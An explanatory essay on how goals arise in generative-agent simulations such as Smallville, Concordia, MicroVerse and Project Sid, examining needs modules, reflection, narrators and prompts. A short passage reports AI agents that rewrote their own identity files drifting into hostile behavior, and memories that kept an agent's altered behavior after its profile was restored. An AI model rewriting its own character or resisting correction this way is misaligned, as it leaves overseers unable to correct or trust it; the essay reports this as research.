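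Downes and colleagues acknowledge several limits to this result. Their environment contained no real dilemma. The store could never run out for good, and no agent's withdrawals affected any other agent, so agents had nothing to gain by cheating. The version with lasting consequences also added arithmetic, a running balance and feedback, so Llama and Nova may just have been solving a newly stated arithmetic problem. Insolvent agents could not answer the final questions. All agents in a version had the same prompt, and more varied characters might have given more varied answers.

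The bankruptcies can also be seen as the result of reasonable restraint, since the agents had read that the store was limited and that its collapse would remove everyone. But they could see their own reserves shrinking, and about a quarter of them still held back until they went bankrupt. A number that threatens an agent with removal evidently does not affect a language model the way hunger affects a person.

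Downes and colleagues would not expect it to, because they distinguish a consequence that persists during a run from learning, in which the outcome changes how the agent behaves from then on. A needs module provides the first, but the model behind it stays the same however often Ana goes hungry. They propose training agents on the results of their own actions and comparing them with agents that only have a balance to maintain. Their pilot did not include such training.

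### Who chose the need

The obvious objection to needs modules is that the designer still supplies the agents' aims, only less directly. Wang and colleagues decided that their agents would want company, how quickly that want would return, and when the program would pass it to the model. D2A's designers gave Alice the overall goal of living comfortably and fulfilling her desires. In the terms used for the party, a need is a supplied aim that the program repeats on a timer, and the visit to the neighbor is a derived step.

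Defenders of built-in needs can reply that people do not choose their needs either. Hunger and loneliness are products of evolution, yet we consider a person's friendships their own, even if they would not have sought them without a need for company. If a motive with an outside origin could not count as one's own, people would have no projects of their own.

This reply answers the complaint that a need cannot be an agent's own because a designer wrote it. Downes and colleagues use the same history to argue the opposite, that a prompt cannot give an agent what evolution and a lifetime of experience give a person. Neither argument explains how a need becomes a project. A lonely person gets from wanting company to planning a Valentine's Day party at a cafe from 5 to 7 pm through habits, friends, skills and things he has seen others do. If a lonely Ana founded a supper club and kept it going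 on evenings when her social meter was full, her need for company would explain why she started it, and the club would be a good candidate for a new aim.

None of these systems has produced anything like the supper club. Wang and colleagues simulated two weekdays, and D2A's longest test had 42 steps. Their agents ate, rested, talked and sought medical help, often at sensible times. The evidence suggests that needs can produce routines and small departures from a plan, but it does not yet show that a need can lead to a project that lasts for days.

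Designers who want longer arcs usually add something besides needs. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) lists later systems built on values, personality and attitudes toward others, and argues for modeling habits as well. Two decades earlier, the makers of The Sims similarly gave characters in the sequel lifetime aspirations, wants and fears, as GameSpot's *The Sims 2 Designer Diary #8* recounts. Gong and colleagues' characters, who kept up projects over 60 simulated days, also had a fixed aspiration, such as becoming a professor. An aspiration like this can guide behavior for much longer than a need for company, which one good conversation can satisfy for a few hours.

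## Whether reflection produces new aims

The profiles of Gong and colleagues' characters include the aspirations that guide them. A person can also form an aspiration by noticing what she keeps coming back to and deciding to do more of it. The nearest equivalent in Smallville is reflection, in which the model writes general statements from an agent's recent memories. If a resident ever acquired an aim that is not in the designers' text, its reflections would be a likely place to find it.

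### How the program writes a reflection

The program adds up the importance scores of the latest events an agent has perceived. When the total passes 150, which happened two or three times a day in Smallville, the agent reflects. Sixteen events as grave as a break-up would be enough, as would 76 as minor as cleaning a room. The program then takes four steps:

1. It gives the model the 100 most recent entries in the memory stream and asks for the three most salient high-level questions they can answer. For Klaus Mueller, one was what topic he is passionate about.
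2. It uses each question as a search query and retrieves the relevant memories, which can include earlier reflections and plans.
3. It numbers these memories and asks the model for five high-level insights, each with the numbers of the statements that support it.
4. It stores each insight as a new memory, with links to the evidence.

Because the search can return earlier reflections, new reflections can build on old ones. Park and colleagues draw the result for Klaus as a tree. The tree has observations of him reading and writing at the bottom, more general statements above them, and the conclusion that he is highly dedicated to his research at the top.

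### What Klaus's reflection adds

The sample prompt for Klaus includes statements that he is writing a research paper, enjoys reading a book on gentrification, and is talking with Ayesha Khan about exercising. From the full list of statements, the model inferred that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, and it cited four of them as evidence.

The input already included Klaus's research and its topic. The model added the word "dedicated", which turns a record of what Klaus did into a claim about what he is like. Park and colleagues explain that the input's statement about enjoying the book was itself an earlier reflection, so the model was partly generalizing from its own generalization. The addition matters because the program can retrieve it long after the afternoon in the library has dropped out of the latest 100 entries, but it describes an aim that Klaus already had.

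The prompts make this kind of result likely. They instruct the model to identify questions the memories can answer and to draw inferences from them, not to decide what Klaus wants or should do next. A reply that Klaus should start a tenants' union would not have followed those instructions. The tree's structure doesn't help produce a project either, because each level is more abstract than the one below, and an aim has to become more specific before an agent can act on it.

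A reflection could still lead to a new aim indirectly, because the searches behind the agent summary are likely to find it. Suppose the model concluded that Klaus cares about tenants. That conclusion could enter his summary and then the next morning's planning prompt, and the model might respond by having him organize a meeting. Nothing in the design rules this out, so we have to look at what the agents did.

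### Choosing company and choosing an aim

In Park and colleagues' main example of the value of reflection, a user asks Klaus which of the people he knows he would most like to spend an hour with. With access only to observations, he picks Wolfgang Schulz, a dormitory neighbor he meets often but only in passing, whereas with reflections he picks Maria Lopez, because the model has inferred that both of them care about research. Similarly, Maria doesn't know what to give Wolfgang for his birthday without reflections, but with them she suggests something related to mathematical music composition. Human raters also found the agents' interview answers more believable when reflections were available.

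In both cases, reflection helped the agent answer a question the interviewer had already raised. Reflection would produce a new aim if, for example, Klaus decided, without being asked, to found a research group with Maria and put the first meeting in his plan.

The sample interview with Klaus is also less clear-cut than the example. When the researchers asked which recent acquaintance he would like to spend time with, he named Ayesha, because they had discussed their research. She was also one of the agents he had interacted with most, so it is unclear from his answer whether he chose her for their shared interests or because they had interacted so often. He added that the two of them planned to exchange tips with Wolfgang over lunch. This lunch, the closest thing to a joint project in the interview, seems to have come from conversations and would help Klaus with the paper he was already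 writing.

### Klaus's inspirations and Isabella's taste for literature

Klaus gives a better candidate for a new aim when the researchers ask what inspires him most. He is a sociology student writing about gentrification, but he lists several subjects that have little to do with either. Most of them clearly match something elsewhere in town.

| What Klaus names | Where else it appears in Smallville |
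|---|---|
| Local politics | John Lin and Tom Moreno like to discuss it, and Sam Moore is running for mayor |
| Medication development | John runs the pharmacy and wants to make getting medication easier |
| Mathematical patterns in nature | The mathematician Giorgio Rossi studies them |
| Creative writing | Ayesha has ideas for creative writing workshops |
| Art and community involvement | Klaus himself credits Abigail Chen and Jennifer Moore |

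The interview does not show where Klaus got each subject. He may have picked up the subject of medications from Mei Lin. In the log of her first day, she talks to Klaus about research and mistakenly takes on her husband's interest in new drugs. The model could also have produced some of these subjects on its own, but so many matches in one short answer make borrowing more likely.

Klaus did not act on the new subjects either. In the same interview, his plans for the evening are still about his research paper, and in his list of inspirations he relates the art and the community work to gentrification. He has picked up the new topics from other residents, but none of them has become an aim.

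Isabella Rodriguez's interest in literature is harder to classify. She voiced it after other agents had suggested a Shakespearean reading session for her party, and in the same answer she said she was exploring ways to promote "creativity and innovation" in her community. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning makes agents this agreeable.

Politeness explains why Isabella welcomed the suggestions, but it does not fully explain why she later told someone else that she liked literature. To produce that answer, the model probably needed her memories of those conversations. If she has spent two days agreeing to suggestions about Shakespeare, it is reasonable to infer an interest in literature, much as it is to infer Klaus's dedication from his reading. The wording of the question may also have contributed, since an agreeable character would tend to say yes when asked whether she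 liked English literature. Isabella's interest is best described as a topic she took up from others out of politeness rather than an aim, because it did not change what she did.

This standard may be too strict for a run of two days. People often pick up an interest from others before they act on it, and a student who hears about local politics for months may eventually run for the council. Smallville therefore cannot show that reflection never leads to new aims.

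Isabella came closer to forming a new aim in the later rerun, when she planned to raise awareness of diabetes after reading an article and reflecting on it. This time, her plan changed as well as her conversation. But the researchers did not test whether reading the article without reflecting would have had the same effect.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Some later systems directly prompt agents to revise their goals or their descriptions. The prompt in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) instructs each agent to update its beliefs, desires and intentions after every round, using only the information supplied. When an agent in such a system reports a new desire, its aims may have changed, or the model may just have filled in the required field.

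Designers also decide which agents can change. In *PersonaArena* (2026), the main character updates its beliefs about its own identity and motives, while the supporting characters keep theirs fixed so that they remain recognizable. *Too Human to Model* (2025) describes the dilemma behind such choices, which is that agents may not respond to years of social change if they stick too closely to their roles, but may stop being the people the researchers wanted to study if they change too freely.

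In the artificial society built by Fan and colleagues, an agent's long-term objective can come from the initial setup, a human user or the agent's own reflection. Reflection also revises a written portrait of the agent, including its beliefs, values and habits. Across 484,823 recorded transitions, the portraits remained coherent, and short-term changes were larger when users steered the agents more, though this association does not prove that the users caused the changes. A new objective is hard to attribute to reflection alone, because users can set objectives directly and even casual chat with them can influence the portrait.

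Gong and colleagues go furthest in asking for new goals, since their model can propose one in every time slot. They found that generating goals reduced repetition somewhat, but the goals were limited in quality and variety and did not reliably build on earlier events. Their full system therefore also generates outside events. In their example, a concert announcement might lead a character with a background in music and art to look for more information and eventually attend. The character would be doing something new, but in response to an event the program supplied.

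The evaluation also rewards goals that fit the character. A language model scored how well the start of each series of related actions was grounded in the character's state or the surrounding world, and the average was 87.7 out of 100. This is a sensible measure of coherence, but a character who took up something unexpected for no visible reason would lose points.

*MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful experiment on how often agents depart from their starting text. It places 25 agents in a desert without enough water for everyone, and an agent that runs out dies. Each agent has a profile with values, moral boundaries, a personality and goals. The prompt always shows the original profile alongside a current version, which the agent can rewrite when it reflects. As in Smallville, reflection starts when the summed importance of new memories reaches a threshold. The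 researchers tried three thresholds in runs of 40 turns, using Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Importance needed for reflection | Agents that revised their profile | Average turn of first revision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 25 | 18.6 |
| 80 | 2 of 25 | 27.0 |
| 150 | 1 of 25 | 35.0 |

Only eight of the 75 agents changed anything. That low rate partly reflects the setup, since the runs were short, almost half the agents died, and the prompt included the statement that "most reflections change nothing, and that is the expected outcome." But the instructions also encouraged change by including the phrase "become whoever you become", and Ng and colleagues acknowledge that showing two versions of the profile may imply that they should differ.

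Agents had more time to change in an earlier set of nine runs, which lasted up to 300 turns. They added 111 moral boundaries in total. The largest group, 27, concerned self-deception, a term that appears nowhere in the prompts. Drusa, a cult leader who spends her followers' devotion "like water", resolved not to use spiritual language to hide a will to power. The resolution is new, but it is a comment on the character the designers wrote. Mire, a ruthless character who started with no boundaries, departed further from the starting text by adding five in one run, although the researchers classified only one as protecting other people.

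A boundary limits what an agent will do but does not give it a new goal. Ng and colleagues counted revisions and boundaries, not new goals, so their results do not show how often reflection produced them. They also caution that a rewritten profile is not evidence of changed behavior. For example, the water trader Hale began with the goal of controlling the price of water. In one run he revised his profile five times, eventually calling himself "capable of self-deception" and distinguishing real change from reorganization, but he never completed a trade. In six of his other runs he died before he could reflect.

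The experiment does not show why the agents wrote what they did. The new boundaries may have come from scarcity, from the model's training to be helpful and harmless, or from the familiar moral language of desert stories. Ng and colleagues propose comparing these agents with ones that have no assigned character, but they have not yet done so.

If an agent did write its own aim, that aim could affect its behavior a good deal. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reviews research on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where behavior depended mainly on each agent's written identity file and much less on feedback from others. Some agents are allowed to edit that file, and the review cites cases in which such edits led to personality changes and hostile behavior.

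Such a change may also outlast the text that introduced it. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a small experiment in which the researcher replaced an agent's cautious self-description with a decisive one and let it accumulate memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Restoring the cautious description did not restore the cautious behavior while those memories remained. The researcher made the edit, so the agent did not choose the new direction itself. But the result suggests that an agent's memories could keep it pursuing an aim it wrote for itself, even after somebody deleted that aim from its profile.

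## Whose initiative it is when a narrator decides what happens

When an agent rewrites its own profile, researchers can compare the two versions and see what it added. Additions from a narrator are harder to trace. In some simulations, a narrator decides how each attempted action turns out, and the narrator's sentences enter the agent's memory alongside its other memories. If the agent later bases a plan on one of those sentences, the plan looks like the agent's own idea.

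The main system of this kind is Concordia, which Google DeepMind released in 2023. It borrows its design from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, where players describe what their characters try to do and a game master tells them what happens. In Concordia, the players are generative agents, and the game master is software that usually relies on a language model too. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, explain that an agent acts by describing what it intends to do, as in "Alex makes breakfast". The action happens in the simulation only once the game master writes an event statement to that effect.

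### One turn in Concordia

The program first assembles a description of the agent from components, each covering one aspect of the agent or its situation. Vezhnevets and colleagues illustrate this with a character, Alice. Her identity component covers the same topics as the agent summary in Smallville. Her plan component describes what she intends to do and can change if an observation makes the plan impossible. A third component gives the time and her latest observations. The model then continues this text by writing what Alice does next.

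The game master has components as well, but they describe the world. Some record where everyone is. Others hold grounded variables, which are quantities that ordinary code tracks, such as money, possessions or votes. A turn goes as follows:

1. The game master updates its components and sends the agent the part it is allowed to know, for example its own location but not other people's.
2. The agent's model writes the attempted action.
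3. The game master combines the attempt with the state of the world and reasons its way to an event statement.
4. The components update. If Alice bought something, her balance falls. If another agent would have noticed, that agent receives an observation.
5. The game master checks whether the episode should end. The clock advances either after each agent's turn or after everyone has had one.

In outline, the two central steps are:

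attempt = model(agent's components)

event = model(game master's components, attempt)

The attempt therefore only partly determines the event. Code can limit the outcome when a grounded variable applies. For example, if Alice tries to spend more money than she has, the game master can tell her that the action was invalid. But most everyday events have no such variable. In one of Vezhnevets and colleagues' examples, the attempt is "Bob calls Alice" and the event statement is "Bob called Alice, but she didn't respond." The steps above don't include consulting Alice's agent before the game master writes that sentence, so the game master decides that she doesn't respond.

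### Winning votes in Riverbend

Concordia came with a sample simulation of a mayoral election in the fictional town of Riverbend, with five agents. The designers supplied the agents' aims: Alice and Bob are running for mayor, Charlie wants to ruin Alice's reputation with disinformation, and the other two have no agenda beyond voting.

The turn below is an invented example based on that setup, with a voter called Dorothy.

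| Sentence | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Alice is running for mayor, and today is election day. | Designer's scenario |
| Alice has $30. | Designer's scenario; code then tracks the amount |
| It is 9 am and Alice is outside the bakery. | Game master |
| Alice will try to win support by talking to people outside the bakery. | Alice's agent |
| Alice meets Dorothy, who is worried about flooding. Alice promises to repair the riverbank and arranges a meeting about it at noon. Dorothy offers to bring her neighbors. | Game master |
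| Alice will go to the town hall and get the room ready for the flood meeting. | Alice's agent, on its next turn |

Alice's agent contributed only the attempt to talk to people outside a bakery that morning, a step derived from her candidacy. The game master completed this half-formed attempt by having her find an issue, make a promise, organize a meeting and recruit a helper. Anyone who reads only the events will conclude that these were Alice's own initiatives.

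Concordia then puts the promise directly into Alice's memory as an observation, where her plan component can use it, and nothing in the wording shows that the promise was somebody else's idea. If Alice lost the election and still campaigned for the riverbank a week later, an observer could reasonably call that a new aim, since no designer supplied it. However, the game master wrote it before Alice's agent did.

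The game master could have resolved the same attempt differently. It could have written only that Dorothy listened and was still undecided, leaving the next move to Alice's agent. It could have had a reporter walk up and offer Alice an interview she had done nothing to find. Or it could have had rain clear the street. If that happened three times in a row, the record would show a candidate who spoke to nobody, although her agent had tried every time.

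Alice's plan can fail because she orders $50 worth of posters with only $30, or because the game master happens to write that it rains. The first failure is fairer because the same rule would stop any agent.

### Decisions written into the scene

The designer's scenario can also contain choices that look like the agent's. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) used Concordia to simulate classic psychology experiments. In one from 1959, people did a dull task and were then paid either a little or a lot to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. In the simulation, participants turn pegs on a board, and the program then inserts a memory that the agent "agrees to tell Bob that the task was enjoyable", for either $5 or $200.

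Every agent agrees, because the designers wrote the agreement. This barely affects the experiment, which measured how enjoyable the agents rated the task afterwards at each level of payment. But the agreement would look like a decision to someone reading the agent's memories.

The early trials reveal more about initiative. The agents often failed to find the pegs boring and instead treated the work as a meditation exercise or a challenge in sustained concentration. Matyas and colleagues attribute this to modern attitudes to work that the model had absorbed in training, and they set out to prevent such "self-generated sub-goals". They had the experimenter explain that the task did not test skill or focus. They also narrowed the question to the agent's next simple action with the pegboard, and gave the agent a memory of finding the task tedious. All these changes proved necessary.

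The finished simulation therefore shows less initiative than the agents had at the start. Their aim of turning a chore into meditation was modest and is familiar from recent human writing, but no designer had supplied it. The researchers had good reason to remove it, since they were testing theories about people who are bored. Someone who saw only the final runs might conclude that these agents never give a task a purpose of their own.

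### What the narrator is for

How much a game master should contribute depends on why someone is running the simulation. In their 2025 account of Concordia, Vezhnevets and colleagues adapt the game designer Ron Edwards's classification of role-playing games to distinguish three kinds of user.

The Evaluationist wants to compare AI systems on equal terms. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes one such comparison, a contest in which 25 teams submitted agents for situations such as haggling over prices or organizing a strike. All the agents used the same language model. The game master decided the results of the agents' attempts and also computed the scores. The ranking can be fair because every team's agents face the same procedure, but it does not show how much of a successful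 strike was the agent's doing.

The Dramatist is a user who wants a good story. For this user, the game master can act as a "narrative director" that creates a hero and a villain and tells the villain in advance what happens in the third act. A candidate in such a simulation might seem far-sighted because the game master had told him what was coming.

The Simulationist wants what Edwards called a "little pocket universe without fudging", in which events follow realistically from the starting conditions. This purpose matters most for finding out where agents' projects come from, and it conflicts with the Dramatist's. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that one scenario cannot serve all these purposes equally well, because a narrator that favors a satisfying story may sacrifice consistency.

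Their Simulationist still uses a narrator. The designer writes code for the mechanics that matter to the research question and leaves other details to the game master. In an election study, the designer would probably code the votes and leave the worried voter outside the bakery to the game master. Even without instructions to tell a good story, a game master may write a familiar one, for the same reason that agents may follow familiar plots. In Matyas and colleagues' simulations, Gemma 2 wrote both the agents' attempts and the game master's text, so any such tendency could affect both.

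The original 2023 plans for Concordia also included a feature called keyframes, which would make agents' actions consistent with a key event later in the story. Vezhnevets and colleagues wanted it because simulations can drift from their intended topic. With a keyframe, an agent's steady progress toward that event would be weak evidence that the agent itself was persistent.

### Menus, consent and coded rules

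Later studies have restricted what agents can attempt or what the game master can add. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, ran 200 short simulations to test whether agents consider what others believe. In one, a character asks "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken, and the right response depends on who knows about the handle. Each agent chose from four actions, so the narrator had no half-formed attempts to complete, and the record shows what the agent chose.

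The game master still wrote the consequences, but did so badly. GPT-4o-mini, which also ran the simulations, rated how well each effect fitted the original situation and the action, and two human annotators checked its ratings. The highest average rating was 2.11 out of 5. This was partly because the game master condensed each action into an event statement and worked out the effects from that summary, which could leave out what a character believed. A narrator can therefore lose an agent's reason for acting even when it cannot change the action. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a newer narrator might do better.

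In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) looked for corruption among agents playing government institutions, such as a treasury or a parliament. They restricted the narrator, a game master they call "strictly reactive". It does not introduce events related to corruption or change agents' decisions, and its prompt contains no preferred outcome. It also checks for consent, so that one agent cannot force another to act. In Riverbend, a similar check should at least stop Alice's attempt from committing Dorothy to bringing her neighbors.

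Coded rules can also settle outcomes. *ID-RAG* (2025), a study of how agents keep a stable identity, describes Concordia's game master as determining outcomes from tracked variables. Dizaji (2024), in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, added a component that tracks the possessions, houses, trades, votes and taxes of six agents. A red house takes wood and stone, so if an event statement reports that Alice built one, a researcher can check whether she had the materials.

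Smallville had no general game master. Game code moved the characters, so no narrator could place Klaus in Hobbs Cafe while he was still in the library. Maria's agreement to help decorate came from a prompt about Maria, not from a narrator. This makes it easier to tell whose initiative led to the invitations and arrivals at Isabella's party than to the events in a freely narrated town.

But a language model still judged how objects changed, and little in Smallville could make an action fail. Once the model had written that Isabella was decorating the cafe, she was decorating it, and no separate step checked whether she had enough streamers. In Concordia, a narrator decides whether an agent's attempt succeeds, while a Smallville agent's attempt usually became the outcome. Success at a practical task in Smallville is therefore weaker evidence of competence than it looks, though the choice of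 task is easier to trace.

### Assigning initiative fairly

Concordia can already produce much of the necessary record, since each run can leave a full trace of an agent's components and the action that followed. The 2023 paper suggests that an auditor who finds a bad action should check whether it was reasonable given the components, then fix the components if it was or the language model if it wasn't. To separate an agent's initiative from the narrator's, the log also has to keep the attempt word for word, store the event statement separately, and label every memory with its source. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru's code comes close by recording the type, agent and content of each step.

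With such a log, we can credit an idea to whoever wrote it first and judge persistence separately. In Riverbend, the game master would get credit for the flood meeting, and Alice's agent for the decision to prepare the room. If the agent kept working on flood protection for ten more turns while the game master added nothing, the agent would get credit for the persistence even though the idea came from the game master. We treat people in much the same way when we credit a politician for building a campaign around a flood she didn't cause.

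Fixed rules would make the log easier to interpret. Code could decide who is outside the bakery. Dorothy's own agent could answer Alice, which Concordia allows by handing a conversation over to a smaller game within the main one. The game master could be allowed to describe what happened but not to add promises, meetings or volunteers. Lucky and unlucky events could come from a prepared list, with the same odds for every agent.

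The studies that come closest to measuring how much a narrator changes do not isolate the narrator's effect. Dizaji compared a game master whose goal was equality with one whose goal was productivity. Agents seemed to build the most houses under the equality goal when the game master decided how to invest everyone's taxes, while under the productivity goal they seemed to build the most when they invested their own. However, Dizaji ran each setting only once, and the game master also set the taxes, so the agents may have been responding to policy rather than narration.

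In Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru's study, GPT-5 mini produced governance failures in 7 of 8 runs under a centralized government but in 3 of 10 under one with an elected parliament and more distributed oversight. The researchers cannot rule out that the game master's handling of messages, disputes and event histories accounts for part of this difference. They listed an ablation of the game master's step-by-step reasoning but did not run it.

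A cleaner test would start many runs from the same saved moment, half with a free narrator and half with a restricted one. The researchers would have to count what Alice's agent attempted, because a free narrator could increase the number of meetings Alice held even if her agent never proposed one.

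## Trades, taxes and religion in Minecraft societies: what the designers' goals supplied

In the video game Minecraft, players dig up blocks and turn them into tools, food and buildings. The game's code determines whether a character has enough wood for a boat, and there is no game master to invent a promise or a helper for an agent. When an agent takes up a project, the idea could have come from the model, the other agents or the designers' instructions.

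Altera, a company that the neuroscientist Robert Yang left MIT to start, built the best-known society of this kind. In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) report that their agents autonomously developed specialized roles, followed and changed laws, and spread a religion. The paper also includes many of the prompts, so readers can check how much of this the designers asked for.

### Ten modules and one decision

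Several of the researchers had worked on Lyfe Agents, the system without a day plan. Their new design, PIANO, runs ten modules at once, including memory, goal generation, social awareness, talking and skill execution. Each module reads and updates a shared record of the agent's state at its own speed, so an agent can react to a threat while a slower module is still planning.

Modules that run in parallel can contradict one another. If Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe, she may answer "Sure thing!" through her talking module while another module sends her off exploring. PIANO therefore has a cognitive controller, a single module that receives a filtered selection of the agent's information, makes all the high-level decisions, and sends them to the modules that control speech and action. Ahn and colleagues point out that designers can also use the filter to control how agents behave, for example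 by always letting social information through to make them very sociable.

In *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*, Mitchell (2025) asked Yang whether the designers had programmed a pro-social attitude into the agents. Yang answered, "We essentially prompt them to be pro-social." Yang thinks a lot of social behavior follows once agents have common sense from the language model and some motivation from their designers. The designers also gave the agents a simple needs module for boredom.

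In the early tests, the researchers gave the agents their goals. They told 25 isolated agents to explore and gather items, and after half an hour each had found 17 kinds on average. In a four-hour run, 49 agents together found about 320 kinds, a third of all those in the game. Another agent, a chef whose task was to hand out scarce food, gave more to the characters he thought valued him most.

The social awareness module, which infers what other agents feel and intend, mattered in larger groups. In a society of 50 agents with different personalities, agents rated another agent 0.37 points higher for each extra point of likeability in its description, on a ten-point scale. Without the social modules, the difference was 0.16 points.

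### Thirty villagers with the same description

The claim about trades comes from a separate experiment. The researchers put 30 agents in a village for 20 minutes with nothing in their inventories. All had the same two traits: they were independent and preferred to work alone, and they let others know what they were doing. They also shared a community goal to survive together and create an efficient village. Their memories contained the locations of the village square, farmland, an oak forest, a pasture with sheep and pigs, and a cave with coal, iron and diamonds.

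The agents' descriptions did not assign them trades. Every five to ten seconds, the model wrote a subgoal for each agent, such as mining oak planks for shelter. After the run, GPT-4o inferred a role from each set of five successive subgoals. The roles included farmer, miner, engineer, guard, explorer and blacksmith, and most agents kept their role over time.

The roles also showed in what the agents did, which is better evidence than the stated subgoals alone. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared the land, artists picked flowers, fishers crafted rods and boats, and guards crafted fences.

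The number of different roles is less certain. One "engineer" had the same subgoal five times in a row, to work on advanced farming techniques such as an automated farm. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that "farmer" would have been equally correct. Such choices affect entropy, the measure they use for the diversity of roles:

entropy = −(sum over all roles of *p* × ln *p*)

Here *p* is the share of agents in a role. If 15 agents farm and 15 mine, the entropy is 0.69. If GPT-4o labels five of the farmers as engineers, the entropy rises to 1.01, even though no agent has changed what it does. GPT-4o also bases each label on only five subgoals, which cover less than a minute.

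### The prompt behind the roles

One of the researchers' criteria was that roles should emerge "without explicit direction or constraints". MIT Technology Review's *These AI Minecraft characters did weirdly human stuff all on their own* (2024) went further and reported that the roles developed "without any prompting". Both descriptions are hard to reconcile with the prompt that produced the subgoals.

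| What the prompt contains | How it could affect the roles |
|---|---|
| The community goal, with an instruction to find one subgoal that serves it | Each agent takes one part of a shared task |
| The two traits | Agents avoid joining in with someone else's work, and announce their own |
| A summary of what the others are doing | The model can pick a job that nobody has taken |
| The agent's current subgoal | The model can simply repeat it |
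| "You CANNOT BUILD. Do NOT choose to be a builder." | One obvious job is ruled out, and the subgoal starts to look like an occupation |
| An instruction to keep the subgoal unless the agent has none or has accomplished it | Staying the same becomes the default |

Suppose the model first writes that Loyd, one of the villagers, should farm to ensure a stable food supply. The next villager's prompt includes the fact that Loyd is farming. She prefers to work alone and remembers a cave full of iron, so the model makes her a miner. A few seconds later, Loyd's prompt includes his farming subgoal and an instruction to keep it unless he has accomplished it. He never will, because a village always needs food. The program repeats the prompt between 120 and 240 times in 20 minutes, and by the end the village has a committed farmer and miner.

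This example is invented, but the printed subgoals look much like it. The agent that GPT-4o classed as a lasting farmer kept setting subgoals about "a stable food supply for the village" in almost identical words. An agent whose subgoal was to finish a fence would have had to choose a new one within minutes.

The ban on building probably reflects the agents' poor spatial reasoning, which made it hard for them to build. Ahn and colleagues still mention builders who crafted fences, so either some agents ignored the ban or GPT-4o labeled agents as builders when they were doing something else.

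*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) proposes that designers of experiments like this one may give an agent a personality, but that an instruction to show or avoid a particular behavior counts as steering. That standard would allow a preference for working alone. The ban on builders and the instruction to keep a subgoal would count as steering, because the experiment was about which roles agents take up and how long they keep them.

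### Martial and artistic villages

In two further versions, the researchers changed only the community goal. One village was to become a military society with advanced technology and strong defenses, and the other an artistic village with "thriving culture, architecture, and art". Scouts and strategists appeared only in the military village, and curators and collectors only in the artistic one.

All the villages had the same pasture, cave and farmland, so their surroundings cannot explain why their roles differed. The difference can be explained by the goal the designers wrote for each village. The role of strategist follows from the goal of being a military village, and the role of farmer from the goal of surviving.

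The model still contributed a good deal. The artistic village's goal does not include the word "curator", and a model that had never read about art would be unlikely to use it. One agent set out to gather unusual materials for the village's museum, although the designers' list of places has no museum. Both additions fit the story account.

### Did the villagers need one another?

The best argument that the agents' roles did not come from the prompt alone is an ablation. When the researchers removed the social awareness module, agents could no longer form profiles of one another, and their roles became much alike and stopped lasting. These agents were still instructed to keep the same subgoal, which suggests that the instruction was not enough to produce lasting roles.

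That argument works only if these agents still received the instruction. They must have had some prompt for subgoals, because Ahn and colleagues inferred their roles, too, from social goals the agents generated themselves. But Ahn and colleagues do not say whether the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

If the instruction to persist remained after the module was removed, then it was not sufficient to keep agents in their roles. One possible reason is that agents who knew nothing about the others chose short tasks, such as collecting wood, and were free to switch once they finished. The logs of their subgoals would show whether this happened. If the instruction disappeared along with the module, the ablation removed both the instruction and social awareness, so we can learn little about social awareness from the loss of lasting roles.

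The lack of variety is easier to interpret. Thirty copies of one model with the same traits, goal and map will tend to give the same answer unless something in their prompts, such as summaries of what the others are doing, sets them apart. So the ablation supports the claim that the division of labor depended on information about other agents, even if the program delivered much of that information in the prompt.

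A cleaner experiment would test all four combinations of including or omitting the summaries and the instruction to persist. If the summaries alone produced lasting roles, Altera's interpretation would be much stronger.

El Kandoussi (2026) ran a related test outside Minecraft in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*. Groups of language models discussed a project, usually a food delivery app, in a shared chat. In the basic version, the prompt gave each agent only its name and a list of the others. Two models then marked every message for behaviors such as taking the lead or agreeing, which gave each agent a profile. A similarity of 1 between profiles means the mix of behaviors was identical.

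| Version | Average similarity between agents |
|---|---|
| Different models | 0.56 |
| Different models, no list of the others | 0.56 |
| Different models, empty prompt | 0.89 |
| Copies of one model | 0.85 |

Copies of one model therefore stayed alike even while talking to each other. If this carries over to Minecraft, conversation alone would not have turned Altera's identical villagers into specialists, and the goal, the map and the instructions must have helped. The comparison is loose, because Altera's villagers had many jobs to choose from, while El Kandoussi measured how agents behaved in a discussion. Leaving out the list of names made no difference, probably because the agents could still read one another's messages.

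El Kandoussi also ran the models in isolation, and only 4 percent of their messages showed any of the behaviors, compared with 64 percent in groups. The difference is less impressive than it looks, because a model running alone can hardly agree with somebody or take the lead.

### The tax vote

In the tax experiment, the designers assigned the trades. Axel, one of 25 constituents, was a builder with a supply of planks, logs and stone. According to his description, he could get materials from miners and buy them from the merchant. The experiment also had three influencers, who campaigned for or against taxes, and a remote election manager. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish teams in which every agent has an assigned role from open-ended simulations in which structure grows out of local interactions. The tax experiment has more in common with the teams.

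Each run lasted 20 minutes. The constitution required agents to put 20 percent of their inventory into a community chest, and they received a signal to do so every two minutes. At minute five, the program prompted them for their opinions on the constitution. The election manager turned these into amendments at minute six, the constituents voted at minute seven, and everyone received the new constitution at minute ten.

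Before the vote, agents paid about 20 percent, as the law required. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the vote cut the rate to between 5 and 10 percent, and payments fell to 9 percent. With pro-tax influencers, payments rose. When the researchers held a vote but kept the old constitution, payments stayed the same, which suggests the agents were responding to the law and not just to the campaign.

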